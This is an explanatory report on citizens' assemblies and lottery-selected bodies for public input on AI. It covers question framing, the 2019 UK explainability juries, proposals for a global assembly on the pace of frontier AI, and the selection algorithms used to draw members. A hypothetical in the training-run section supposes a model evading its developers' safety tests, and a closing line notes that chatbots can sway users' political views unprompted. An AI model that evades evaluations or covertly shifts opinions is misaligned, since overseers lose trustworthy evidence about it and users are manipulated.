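# Citizens' assemblies and other randomly selected bodies for public input on AI

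## What citizens' assemblies are and which AI questions to give them

A citizens' assembly is a group of members of the public, chosen by lottery, who spend several days learning about a public question, discuss it and vote on recommendations. Ireland has held several, and France convened a Citizens' Convention on Climate to turn a long-term emissions target into concrete policies. AI is a newer subject for such bodies. In 2019 a British regulator and a health research center asked two small groups how far automated decisions need to be explained. By September 2026 two prominent advocates were proposing a worldwide assembly to help decide how fast companies develop their most powerful AI systems.

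Sortition means choosing the members of a body by lottery instead of by election or appointment. A mini-public is any group of ordinary people, chosen at least partly by lottery, that learns about an issue, discusses it and gives a judgment. The lottery is meant to produce a group that resembles the population, including people who would never volunteer for a political meeting. Members need time to learn because few arrive with settled views on, say, how automated medical diagnosis should work.

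Mini-publics come in several forms. A citizens' assembly usually has 40 to 150 members. A citizens' jury is smaller, usually 12 to 30 people, who hear witnesses and answer a narrow question. Ned Crosby of the Jefferson Center in the United States devised it in 1971. In a Deliberative Poll, members answer the same survey before and after discussion and write no joint recommendations. Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, written for the OECD (an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich democracies), describes twelve models. It separates those that produce informed recommendations, such as the assembly and the jury, from those that record citizens' opinions, such as the Deliberative Poll. A written recommendation comes with reasons and compromises, and the convener (the government, company or institute that commissions the body) can answer it point by point.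 A Deliberative Poll spares members the pressure to agree, but the convener has to decide how to interpret the survey results.

### How they differ from polls and open consultations

An ordinary opinion poll asks a representative sample for immediate answers. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collected five national polls from that year. The pollsters worded their questions differently, but across the five, between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The results make the direction of opinion clear, but not what people would give up for a slower pace or who they think should impose it. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that 63% of Americans favor a pause in AI development and data center construction so that safeguards can be put in place. That figure combines two proposals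 with different consequences, so someone who objects mainly to a nearby data center may be counted as supporting both. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, writes that polls give only broad indicators of how the public may judge particular proposals.

Open consultations have the opposite problem. They allow long, reasoned answers, but only from people who hear about them and choose to write. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three governments' calls for comment on AI. The United States asked about models whose weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) are openly available, and received 326 submissions. Colombia received 73 on a draft national roadmap for ethical AI, and Australia received 510 on a discussion paper on responsible AI. Academics sent 42 of the Colombian responses, and only one respondent was classed as an individual.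 Individuals sent 74% of the American comments, but Aaronson and Moreno found that the call mainly reached people who already had a stake in the dispute over open models.

The design of the calls explains some of this. American officials asked nine questions with 52 sub-questions and gave people about five weeks to respond. Most respondents answered only a few. Colombia's science ministry allowed just over a week and did not attach the draft roadmap to its announcement. It published the final version six days after the deadline, with the draft's structure and content unchanged. Australia allowed two months and added roundtables and an online town hall with 345 participants. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments really changed policy in response. That conclusion seems a little hard on Australia, whose government published a reply matching public concerns to measures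 and set up a temporary expert group on AI safeguards.

A mini-public can fix two of these faults because its organizers actively recruit members and prepare them. But a government ministry can still ignore an assembly's report, just as it can ignore 510 submissions.

### Setting the charge

The charge is the question given to a mini-public and the limits on what it may recommend. Much of the mini-public's value depends on the charge, which the convener writes before the members arrive.

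*Clear purpose*, a standard from Involve, a British charity that runs public participation, covers the convener's honesty as well as the wording of the question. The decision must still be open. The convener must have the power to act on the core of the answer and must say at the start what members cannot change. Decision-makers should publicly promise to respond in detail. Involve reserves assemblies for problems with hard trade-offs because they take far more time and money than other methods.

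DemocracyNext, a foundation that promotes citizens' assemblies, published a checklist called *Choosing and wording the question* (2023). It recommends issues that have no clear right answer and need public judgment alongside expert views. It advises against issues that are purely technical, need only a yes or no, demand an immediate response, or already have a solution that the public would just rubber-stamp. For wording, it recommends avoiding compound questions, using "should" only with good reason, and stating the trade-off in the question or in a sentence beside it. The OECD's *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes* call for the assembly's task to be framed as a neutral question in plain language, tied to a defined public problem. The RSA, a British society that works on social policy, also suggests testing the question on residents and politicians, and ideally drafting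 it with them.

Suppose a city council wants advice on automation. It could ask an assembly, "Under what conditions may the city use automated systems to decide benefit claims?" This question is narrow enough to answer but open enough to need discussion. A supporting sentence can explain the trade-off between faster decisions and errors that claimants may struggle to contest. "What should we do about AI?" is too broad and invites a list of wishes, while "Should we buy this system for benefit claims?" reduces several days of discussion to a yes-or-no vote.

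AI questions are also difficult because most of them combine a value judgment with a forecast. How likely a more powerful model is to help someone build a weapon is a factual question, even if the answer is uncertain. Members can question witnesses about it and notice when the witnesses disagree, but they have no special ability to settle the disagreement by majority vote. How much of that risk is worth accepting for faster medical research is a value judgment, which has no expert answer. A convener therefore has to separate the two, either by fixing the facts in advance or by asking what members would recommend if the risk turned out to be a given size.

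### A hard case: pausing a training run

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an August post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are well suited to articulating values, including how much risk a society will accept and for what. Xiyue considers them badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, because diagnosis is urgent, needs specialists and may involve information that is dangerous to spread. For emergencies, Xiyue proposes that an assembly set limits on action beforehand and that officials act quickly within them. An assembly could later review whether institutions had acted legitimately. The post is a short conceptual argument whose main example is the French climate convention, so the best way to judge it is to apply it to a difficult case.

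A training run is the long computation, often lasting weeks or months, that produces a new AI model. Suppose that halfway through one, the developer's staff find signs that the model is evading their tests. "Should they pause?" fails nearly every item on DemocracyNext's list as a charge for an assembly, because it is technical, urgent and answerable in one word. Xiyue's scheme splits it into better questions. Engineers and outside evaluators establish what the model is doing. An assembly that met months earlier has answered three separate questions: what level of danger requires a stop, who may order one, and what the developer must show before resuming. A later assembly examines whether everyone kept to those rules.

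The scheme runs into trouble when values have to be turned into measurements. Members might say that they will not accept more than a tiny chance of mass casualties. Nobody can measure that chance directly, so specialists have to replace it with something they can observe, perhaps a score on a test of dangerous abilities. Their choice of test and cutoff largely determines how often training stops, which gives them much of the power that the assembly appeared to hold. Later review helps, though the reviewers may be unable to see the sensitive evidence.

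Deciding what to do when competent experts disagree is one part of the problem that does belong to ordinary members, though Xiyue does not single it out. A rule that training continues until someone demonstrates danger and a rule that it stops until someone demonstrates safety can produce opposite results from the same evidence. Choosing between them means deciding who bears the consequences of a mistake. If a convener can ask only one question about pauses, which rule to adopt would be a reasonable choice.

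A general slowdown across the industry is also an easier subject for an assembly than a single training run. The decision isn't needed within days, and members can weigh the delayed benefits against the reduced risks and consider how both would be distributed.

### A worked charge: the UK juries of 2019

The British juries of 2019 instead worked from facts fixed in advance. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, was preparing guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people they affect. According to the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), officials considered surveys and focus groups but judged them less useful for such a complex subject. Together with a health research center at the University of Manchester, the ICO commissioned two citizens' juries of 18 people each. Each jury met for five days, the first in Coventry and the second in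 Manchester the following week. Jefferson Center's *Citizens Juries Artificial Intelligence* gives the Coventry dates as February 18 to 22.

The charge asked whether AI systems should explain their decisions even at some cost in accuracy. The original wording breaks the advice above, since it opens with "should" and takes a yes or no, but the organizers made the question workable by adding scenarios. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes four: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation program instead of prosecution. In each, jurors chose among three imaginary systems. One was 75% accurate, below a human expert, and gave a full explanation. Another matched human experts at 85% and gave a partial explanation. The last was 95%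 accurate and gave no explanation. Jurors did not have to guess how well AI would perform, so they could focus on how much accuracy they would trade for an explanation.

For two days they heard witnesses, among them one who argued for accuracy and one who argued for explanation. They spent the next two days on the scenarios, voting anonymously after each, and the fifth on general questions. A panel of three outsiders checked the materials for bias. The combined votes of the 36 jurors were:

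| System | Stroke | Kidney | Job shortlist | Rehabilitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% accurate, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| 85% accurate, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| 95% accurate, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors cared about getting the right result fast. "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won," one group wrote of the kidney match. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, can use an explanation to improve, and an offender can use one to challenge a biased decision. The ICO reports that, on the general questions, no juror wanted explanations in every context, and most thought AI should give an explanation where a human normally would. Van der Veer and colleagues concluded that policymakers should consider rules for each domain instead of a universal right to an explanation, and the findings informed the ICO's guidance.

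These votes are limited evidence of what the wider public thinks. The two juries saw the same materials and largely agreed, except on recruitment, where 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle system while Manchester split evenly among all three. With groups this small, it is impossible to tell whether that difference came from the cities or from how the two discussions happened to go. The jurors were also not a random sample of the public, because they were chosen from 451 people who answered advertisements for the 36 places.

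The framing is a more serious worry. The ICO acknowledged that the choice between accuracy and explanation may be a "false dichotomy", because developers can sometimes explain highly accurate systems too. Fixing the facts in advance makes a question answerable, but the answer applies only where those facts hold. The ICO also conceded that the materials may have overemphasized accuracy, and that the questions encouraged jurors to think of the majority who receive a correct decision. Industry participants who later discussed the results wondered whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being the patient with the wrong diagnosis. A kidney patient and a stroke support worker spoke in the medical scenarios, while recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems, spoke in the others. This difference in witnesses may explain some of the gap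 between the jurors' answers on medicine and their answers on the other scenarios.

### Who should convene, and at what scale

Involve's rule that the convener must be able to act on the answer often determines which questions a convener can ask. A hospital trust can ask about its own diagnostic software, a legislature about a statute, and an AI company about its model specification, the written account of how its model should behave. The rule does not help with questions about AI as a whole, because no authority governs AI worldwide.

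Proposals to fill the gap go back several years. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, made an early case for giving randomly selected citizens a part in governing AI, and Davies (2024), in *OpenGovHub discussion*, announced a debate in Washington on five practical proposals for bringing citizens from across the globe into the subject. The most detailed recent plan is that of Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, would prefer a global, in-person process lasting several years. Since there may not be time, she proposes three tiers that run at different speeds:

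- AI models already in wide use interview people around the world about what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months they produce an interim draft, broken down by region so that real disagreements stay visible.
- People then deliberate with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct or replace what the models wrote.
- Local and national citizens' assemblies follow, ideally with referenda, and feed a concluding global assembly that can ratify, amend or discard the earlier text. The United Nations would convene it.

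The opening tier depends on the reach of a few companies. OpenAI alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. Landemore admits that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity, and she cites an investigation by *The Economist* in which the values of many of 25 leading models were more extreme than those of average respondents in 88 countries. Using several models in dialogue would leave a record of their disagreements, but a handful of companies would still control them all. She points to Meta's online forums and to experiments at OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that the individual components work.

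Only the last tier clearly relies on citizens' assemblies. The first is an open consultation with a far better interviewer, but respondents still select themselves, which is the defect Aaronson and Moreno found in ordinary open consultations. A billion potential respondents make the sample larger without making it representative. The questions are also much broader than any manual on charges would allow. The first tier is a good way to find out what the later assemblies should discuss, but a much weaker source of even a provisional constitution.

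A month later, Landemore and Tang (2026) proposed a more specific job for a global assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. The essay followed a September 12 call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow AI progress, which the heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly endorsed. Landemore and Tang argue that agreement among executives cannot stop the race, because each company fears its rivals and the US and Chinese governments fear each other.

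They describe both contests as a stag hunt, a game named after a parable of Rousseau's. The hunters catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. In the simplest version, the stag is worth *s* to each hunter, the hare is worth *h*, and a failed hunt is worth nothing. A hunter who believes that the others will all stay with probability *p* does better by staying when *p* × *s* > *h*, or *p* > *h*/*s*. If a safe, shared slowdown is worth three times as much as a lead in the race, each player needs to believe there is more than a one-in-three chance that all the others will cooperate. Cooperation therefore depends on raising *p* and doesn't require a world government to enforce it.

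For that, Landemore and Tang say, the players need verification and a witness they all believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which is a start on verification. But evaluators the labs bring in, who judge against limits the labs set, cannot reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and national governments.

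The argument is strongest on independence, since people drawn from many countries have no shares in a lab and don't answer to a ministry. It is weaker on their ability to witness compliance, because checking whether a company has kept to an agreed pace requires measurement, the kind of task Xiyue gives to specialists. An assembly could plausibly set the limits, approve the evaluators and judge whether a breach was excusable, but it would have to rely on someone else's account of what happened inside the data center.

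The most obvious objection to all of this is that it is too slow, and Landemore concedes much of that by designing tiers. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* suggests that deliberation may be a deliberate way to slow things down "just enough" to reach legitimate and safer decisions. That is reasonable for a law but doesn't help in an emergency, where bounds agreed beforehand are more useful. Another possibility is a standing body. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a national council of 100 representative Americans, serving two-year terms after three months of briefing, who would select three constitutions for AI models from a pool of candidates. Such a council would already know the subject when a question arrived, but its members would choose among texts they did not write, some of them from the AI companies, after training on materials that government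 and industry experts compiled.

The objection about government incentives is harder to answer. Donald Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026, and Hendrix quotes him telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". Austin thinks financial and political incentives all favor acceleration. The stag hunt assumes that governments prefer a shared slowdown to a lead over their rivals. If a government prefers the lead, learning that its rivals will slow gives it no reason to join them. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best move whatever others do, and a credible witness cannot change that. Landemore and Tang reply in effect that leaders misjudge their own interest, because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including whoever holds it. They may be right, but an assembly would have to persuade leaders of this before it could reassure them that their rivals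 will slow too.

In her August plan, Landemore expects authority to come slowly, as it did for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments and campaigners invoke even though no court enforces it. States that refused to take part would lose access to joint safety research and to favorable arrangements for chips and computing power. That threat works on countries that need chips, but it works poorly on the United States, whose cooperation would be needed to carry it out.

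In *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) argue that the money would be better spent on local and regional engagement than on a global assembly. Chwalisz heads DemocracyNext, so this is a disagreement among supporters of assemblies. They object that no public authority "with teeth" exists at the global level. They also note that the earlier global assembly on climate produced a declaration of seven lofty one-sentence statements, and they find it hard to name any concrete effect it had. Local bodies, they argue, know the setting in which a system will operate, earn trust by being close at hand, help a community give its informal consent, and let residents shape policy with the officials who will carry it out. One database already lists 153 local efforts to govern AI, not all of them assemblies.

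The climate example is one case, and its declaration might have been more precise if the assembly had been given a clearer question, though the point about enforcement would still stand. But a city that sets rules for AI in its schools has no influence over training runs on other continents, which are the source of the risks that alarm Landemore and Tang. Verhulst and Chwalisz accept that governance needs both local and global levels, and they present local work as the place to begin. They also suggest EU-wide assemblies on new technologies, which would answer more of the objections than either city or global assemblies. The EU writes binding AI law for a market that developers are reluctant to leave, so it could act on the recommendations of an assembly it convened.

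## Choosing members by lottery

No one has to serve in a citizens' assembly, so organizers choose its members in two stages. They invite a large random sample of the population, then draw the members from the people who accept. The draw usually has quotas, which set a minimum and maximum number of seats for groups such as age bands. Political theorists who praise selection by lottery tend to imagine drawing the panel directly from the population, as de Azevedo and Gölz note in *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026). In practice, only about 2 to 5% of the people invited respond, according to Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (2021). This creates self-selection bias, because only some of the people invited agree to take part.

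Organizers need a list of people to draw from, which is easier to find in some countries than in others. Swiss organizers can get addresses from the Federal Statistical Office. German municipalities hold their own population registers, so organizers there have to first pick towns, then residents. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) offers algorithms for choosing the towns and tests them on data from Germany's assembly on nutrition. French organizers dial random telephone numbers.

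### The EPFL assembly

EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, used a two-stage lottery in 2025 for an assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives figures for each step. The organizers wrote to 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age group and sex. The letter asked people to fill in a short questionnaire about AI and say whether they would attend a four-day assembly. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 (2.5% of the addresses) were interested and available. The organizers drew 40 members, who met over two weekends in November and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI and a label for work made by humans.

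The draw used targets for age, sex, education and political self-placement, and the organizers also sought a balance of cantons. They gave each volunteer a selection probability, adjusted so that the group would come as close as possible to all the targets at once. These were looser than quotas, because the draw could miss them. When someone refused, the organizers drew a replacement from the other volunteers in the same way. The report names the categories but not the number of seats intended for each, so an outsider cannot check how near the draw came. It does compare the people at each step:

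| | 734 respondents | 177 volunteers | 40 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Political left (0–3 on a 10-point scale) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Political right (8–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

Vaud probably had a surplus of volunteers because EPFL is in the canton and the journey was short. The draw more than offset the surplus of graduates. It seems to have done less to correct the political imbalance, but the numbers are very small. The 8.1% on the right were three of the 37 people who answered, and four would have matched the survey. Jura is a small canton but supplied eight members, one fewer than Vaud. The EPFL AI Center attributes this to refusals, replacements and chance.

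A bigger distortion may have come earlier, when about nine in ten of the people who received the letter did not answer it. The table has no information on them. The EPFL AI Center suspects that the technical subject put off some people who felt they knew too little about AI.

### What quotas can and cannot repair

In an invented example of how quotas work, organizers invite 10,000 people, 4,000 graduates and 6,000 non-graduates. 6% of the graduates and 2% of the non-graduates accept, which gives 240 and 120 volunteers. A plain draw for 40 seats would select about 27 graduates (40 × 240/360), although graduates are 40% of the population. Quotas of 16 seats for graduates and 24 for non-graduates match each group's share of the population.

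They do so by giving volunteers unequal chances. A graduate who volunteers has a 16 in 240 chance of being selected, or about 7%, while any other volunteer has a 24 in 120 chance, or 20%. Among everyone invited, the two groups have the same chance, because the lottery selects 16 of the 4,000 graduates and 24 of the 6,000 others, which is 0.4% of each group.

Within each group, though, the people who accept may still differ from those who don't. Suppose a quarter of each group follows AI closely and is more willing to take part. Among graduates, 12% of these followers and 4% of the rest accept, compared with 5% and 1% among non-graduates. There are still 240 graduate and 120 non-graduate volunteers, but followers of AI make up half of the first group and 75 of the second. A panel that meets its education quotas exactly will therefore contain about 23 followers, instead of the 10 that would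 match their share of the population. A plain draw would have produced about 22. The education quota makes the imbalance slightly worse because it takes more members from the non-graduate volunteers, among whom followers are more overrepresented.

The obvious remedy is to add a quota for interest in AI or opinions about it. Organizers can set one only if they ask volunteers about these and know how the population would answer. EPFL's organizers asked their respondents about AI, and 47% called themselves familiar with it, while 37% felt positive about it and 31% negative. The stated targets for the draw included neither familiarity nor attitude. DemocracyNext's *before the assembly* recommends selecting by demographics and, in some contexts, by attitude.

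The 2021 Global Assembly, which brought together 100 people from around the world to discuss the climate, set a quota for members' views on climate change. Its members included 60 who considered it a global crisis, 32 who did not and 8 who did not know, almost exactly the shares in United Nations survey data. Its independent evaluation, *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023), reports that arguments denying the urgency of the problem remained marginal in the discussions despite the quota. The evaluators give the experts' role in setting the terms of debate as one possible reason.

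Opinions on AI are also hard to measure consistently. American polls on the pace of AI got different results depending on how the question was worded, so a quota on that opinion would need a question copied word for word from a good national survey. A quota on familiarity with AI, or on use of it, is easier to defend because it directly addresses the most likely source of bias and does not label members as supporters or opponents before they have heard any evidence. If the assembly is considering something as divisive as a pause in AI development, a quota on opinion is probably still worth the trouble, because critics will otherwise suspect that the convener packed the panel.

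### Drawing a panel when quotas overlap

With quotas on a single trait, organizers can hold a separate draw for each group. The ten real assemblies that Flanigan and colleagues studied had between four and eight categories of quota, and every volunteer counted toward all of them. A separate draw for each combination of traits is impractical, because four age bands, two sexes, three levels of education, three political bands and seven cantons make 504 combinations for 40 seats. Organizers therefore limit each trait separately and look for 40 volunteers who together satisfy all the limits. If they fill the seats one at a time, the last seat may have to go to a young, right-leaning woman from Jura without a degree when no such person has volunteered. No known method finds a valid panel quickly in every case.

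Older software chose members one by one, avoiding choices likely to make a valid panel impossible. It usually found a valid panel, but it didn't control each volunteer's chance of being chosen. In one assembly, 312 people volunteered for 35 seats, so an equal chance would have been 11.2%. Flanigan and colleagues found that the old method gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.32% or less. The people it nearly excluded tended to have several overrepresented traits.

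Their replacement, LEXIMIN, directly sets the probability λ(*P*) of drawing each valid panel *P*. A volunteer's chance of a seat is the sum of λ(*P*) over all the panels that include that volunteer. LEXIMIN makes the lowest individual chance as high as possible, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on. There are far too many valid panels to list, so the program starts with a few and finds the fairest lottery among them. It then adds whichever panel would improve fairness most and repeats until no new panel helps. A random draw from the finished lottery picks the panel.

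In the assembly with 312 volunteers, LEXIMIN raised the lowest chance of selection to 6.7%. Across all ten assemblies, the lowest chance was between 26% and 65% of an equal share. The method also allows a public draw. For an assembly in Michigan, organizers turned the result into 1,000 numbered panels and drew three digits from lottery machines to choose one. Each volunteer could see how many of the panels included them.

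LEXIMIN does not limit how high a volunteer's chance of selection can be. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain that volunteers who guess which traits are scarce can claim to have them and raise their own chance of selection to certainty. Quotas on attitudes are especially vulnerable because nobody can check an opinion against a document. The risk is smaller when only people who receive a random letter can volunteer, because an organized group cannot arrange to be sent one.

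De Azevedo and Gölz propose drawing instead from all the valid panels with equal probability. This is equivalent to picking 40 names at random and starting again until a draw meets the quotas, but much faster. In tests on 86 real lotteries, the method produced a panel in 78. It resists false claims better than LEXIMIN, and its panels tend to contain a wider mix of combined traits. When the researchers removed one category from the quotas, such as age, the method was also more likely to satisfy that category by chance. However, it gives volunteers a lower minimum chance of selection than LEXIMIN does. Across 47 of the lotteries, that minimum averaged 3.4%, compared with 8.0% under LEXIMIN and 2.1% under the old software. Neither method corrects for self-selection, since both draw only from people who volunteered.

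### Dropouts and alternates

Months can pass between the draw and the opening day, and some members never arrive. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, looked at records from 25 American and Canadian assemblies. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without stable housing and those with the least education dropped out at higher rates. A panel that met its quotas when it was selected can therefore miss them on opening day, when it is too late to recruit anyone new.

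Organizers commonly keep alternates ready. Some draw a complete second panel under the same quotas and pay its members to attend the first day. Others add extra members from groups in which they expect dropouts. Suppose 15% of non-graduates and 5% of graduates drop out of the invented assembly. The organizers would expect to lose 3.6 of the 24 non-graduates and 0.8 of the 16 graduates, so a pool of five alternates should have about four non-graduates and one graduate, rather than the three and two that the original quotas would give.

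Assos and colleagues extend this reasoning to many traits at once. Their program uses data from past assemblies to estimate each member's probability of dropping out, then simulates 300 sets of dropouts. It looks for the group of alternates that would violate the quotas least, on average, if the best replacements were chosen from it each time. When the estimated probabilities were correct, a group of alternates half the size of the panel did as well as having everyone left in the pool available.

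Results were more mixed for the actual dropouts in three American assemblies. The full method did best in one, but a simpler version that gave everyone the same probability of dropping out did better in the other two, which suggests that the estimates of individual probabilities were poor. The simpler version also beat current practice in the simulations, so organizers without good records can still benefit. A more basic drawback is that the program chooses alternates by calculation instead of by lot, and so may favor people who are less likely to drop out. EPFL avoided this by choosing replacements at random, but that works only while there is still time to telephone the next person.

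### What 40 people can represent

Even a perfectly run draw produces a small sample. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* holds some view, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 40 members and an evenly split population, that is about 15 percentage points. If 24 of the 40 arrive in favor of licensing AI developers, support in the population could plausibly be from 45% to 75%. A minority that makes up 5% of the population will be missing from about 13% of simple random draws of 40 people (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). With 100 members, the margin of error falls to about 10 points and the chance of missing the minority falls to under 1%.

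Quotas can guarantee seats for a minority and reduce the error on views that correlate with the traits they cover. But the formula assumes that everyone invited takes part, so it leaves out self-selection. It also applies only to the opinions members arrive with. After several days of discussion, members have influenced one another, so their votes are no longer 40 independent pieces of evidence. The disagreement between the Coventry and Manchester juries over job applications showed how far two such groups can diverge.

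Organizers accept small numbers so that members can talk with one another. Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* gives this reason for keeping worldwide bodies to about 100 people. A convener who wants to estimate what percentage of the public holds a view should pay for a survey as well. EPFL's 734 respondents would give a margin of error of under 4 percentage points if they were a simple random sample, but the 10% response rate makes it doubtful that they were.

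### Whom to draw from when a product crosses borders

EPFL's organizers could draw members from the residents of one region. A company that offers the same model in a hundred countries has no such obvious boundary. It could most easily draw from its users, because it already has their accounts and they know the product. But a model also affects people who never use it, such as a job applicant whom an employer screens with it or an illustrator whose work was used to train it. A lottery among users would leave them out, along with people who avoid AI on principle. In the EPFL survey, 30% of respondents had not used ChatGPT or a similar assistant in the past year.

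Drawing members from citizens or residents suits a government, which has registers of them and can act on the assembly's recommendations, but it excludes foreigners affected by the government's decisions. The fairest pool would be everyone affected, but no list of those people exists, and for a widely used model they may be most of humanity. A company could reasonably draw from all adults in the countries where it operates, with a quota to match the proportions of users and non-users in that population.

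The 2021 Global Assembly tried to draw its members from the whole world. According to Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, the organizers used a NASA database of population density to pick 100 points on the globe by lottery, so that densely populated areas were more likely to be chosen. The points fell in 49 countries, with 18 each in China and India and five in the United States. At each point the organizers looked for a local host organization and asked it to find four to six candidates by knocking on doors and talking to people in the street. These methods were meant to reach people without a phone or a formal address. A second lottery then chose one person per point from a pool of 675, balancing gender, age, education and views on climate change.

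The final group matched the world's population closely on those traits, but Curato and colleagues found that recruitment was often far from random. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between host and candidate, but some members described their hosts as friends, and others knew them from language courses or had worked with them in civil society groups. Pandemic lockdowns ruled out door-knocking in many places, and hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to approach strangers about a political event. A host in a Latin American city said street recruitment might be possible in Europe but was too dangerous in their city.

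The evaluators are undecided about how much it matters that members were recruited through acquaintances. This favors people who already have connections to campaign groups, but an impersonal lottery may be impossible in close-knit communities. For a body on AI, the first concern seems more serious, because an organization that can host online meetings probably has contacts who are more at ease with technology than their neighbors. The worldwide assembly that Landemore and Tang propose would need hosts with more time and money, and independent checks on how those hosts found their candidates.

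An assembly on AI would also have to decide whether everyone should have the same chance of being selected. The 2021 lottery picked no locations in Haiti, the Bahamas or the Pacific islands, which are among the places most exposed to climate change. Democracy Without Borders reports that the organizers of the 2026 Global Assembly on Food and Climate, which had 105 members from more than 60 countries, adjusted the location lottery to overrepresent vulnerable regions slightly. To do the same for AI, organizers would first have to agree on who is most exposed to its effects. Call-center workers in Manila and people living beside a data center in Virginia could both argue that they are.

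## Informing members, running the discussion and measuring its effect

After the lottery, members of most mini-publics study a briefing, talk in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then give their judgment in a survey or a vote. The convener can influence the result at each step, whether on purpose or by accident.

### From the briefing to the final vote

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has sponsored several Deliberative Polls on AI, which the Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University designs and runs. The best documented took place over a weekend in October 2023 and asked how chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants received a briefing, also available as videos, with arguments for and against each of 38 policy proposals. An advisory committee vetted the briefing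 and supplied many of the experts who later answered questions. Because the briefing and the answers depended partly on the same people, an objection that the committee had overlooked could easily stay out of both. It is safer to have different people vet the briefing and answer questions, and to let each side of a dispute write its own best argument.

Wording can bias a briefing even when its arguments are balanced. One of Meta's proposals would let chatbots draw on earlier chats without telling the user, "to offer the best user experience". The phrase describes a benefit but omits other ways a company might use the conversations, such as selecting advertisements. Critics should therefore see both the briefing and the exact survey questions before the event. They should also look for missing options, because participants in a Deliberative Poll can rate only the proposals they are given.

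Small groups let people talk who would never speak in a hall of 300, but a confident member or an opinionated facilitator can dominate a table of ten. Organizers can assign seats at random, reshuffle the groups between sessions and record how long each person speaks. Facilitators should ask for arguments that nobody has made yet, without adding their own.

Near the end of each session in Meta's forum, the groups agreed on questions for a panel of competing experts. This gives members some control over the evidence, but the convener still picks the panel. Two engineers from rival companies, for example, may disagree about how a chatbot should personalize its answers but both assume that it should. Meta describes its panelists as "industry experts" whose duties include correcting misinformation, which gives them considerable power when the facts are in dispute. A convener can guard against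 this by disclosing who funds the experts, giving them equal time on each question and letting members call a witness of their own. Equal time can mislead if it makes a fringe claim look like half of expert opinion, so the briefing should describe where most specialists stand on questions of fact. Publishing all the groups' questions would show whether the organizers dropped the awkward ones.

An anonymous final survey protects members from group pressure. In an assembly, the greater danger is that staff turn members' notes into polished recommendations that no member fully agreed to. Members should vote on the final text clause by clause, and those who disagree should be able to attach their reasons.

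### AI moderators, summarizers and simulated members

Stanford's online platform, rather than a person, moderated the small groups in Meta's forum. It managed the speaking queue in each video call, prompted quiet participants, intervened when someone was uncivil and moved the group through the agenda. It ran 166 small groups, according to CDDRL, the Stanford center that houses the lab. Training human facilitators for that many groups in four languages would have been expensive, and their styles would have varied. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether deliberation with an AI-assisted moderator can produce the same effects as face-to-face Deliberative Polls. If it can, organizers could afford far larger events. The paper mentions an older proposal for a "Deliberation Day", on which a whole country would meet in small groups before an election.

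An automated moderator also repeats its mistakes in every group. A human facilitator who cuts off discussion of privacy affects one group, but software that does the same affects all 166, and comparing the groups would not reveal the problem. In a 2025 forum on AI glasses that used the same platform, over 90% of American participants agreed that it gave everyone a chance to take part, but 20% agreed that it "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions", the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports. Some of them may have been referring only to prompts to consider the other side. A convener could test whether the platform influences opinions by randomly assigning some groups to human facilitators and comparing the results.

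Participants in the glasses forum could also question a chatbot that drew only on the briefing materials, and 56.5% of the Americans did. It let them ask basic questions without embarrassment, but it had the same gaps as the briefing. The conversations were also private, so nobody else in the group could challenge what the chatbot said. Chatbots can shift people's political views even without being instructed to persuade, so organizers should save the conversations, with participants' consent, and have critics check a sample.

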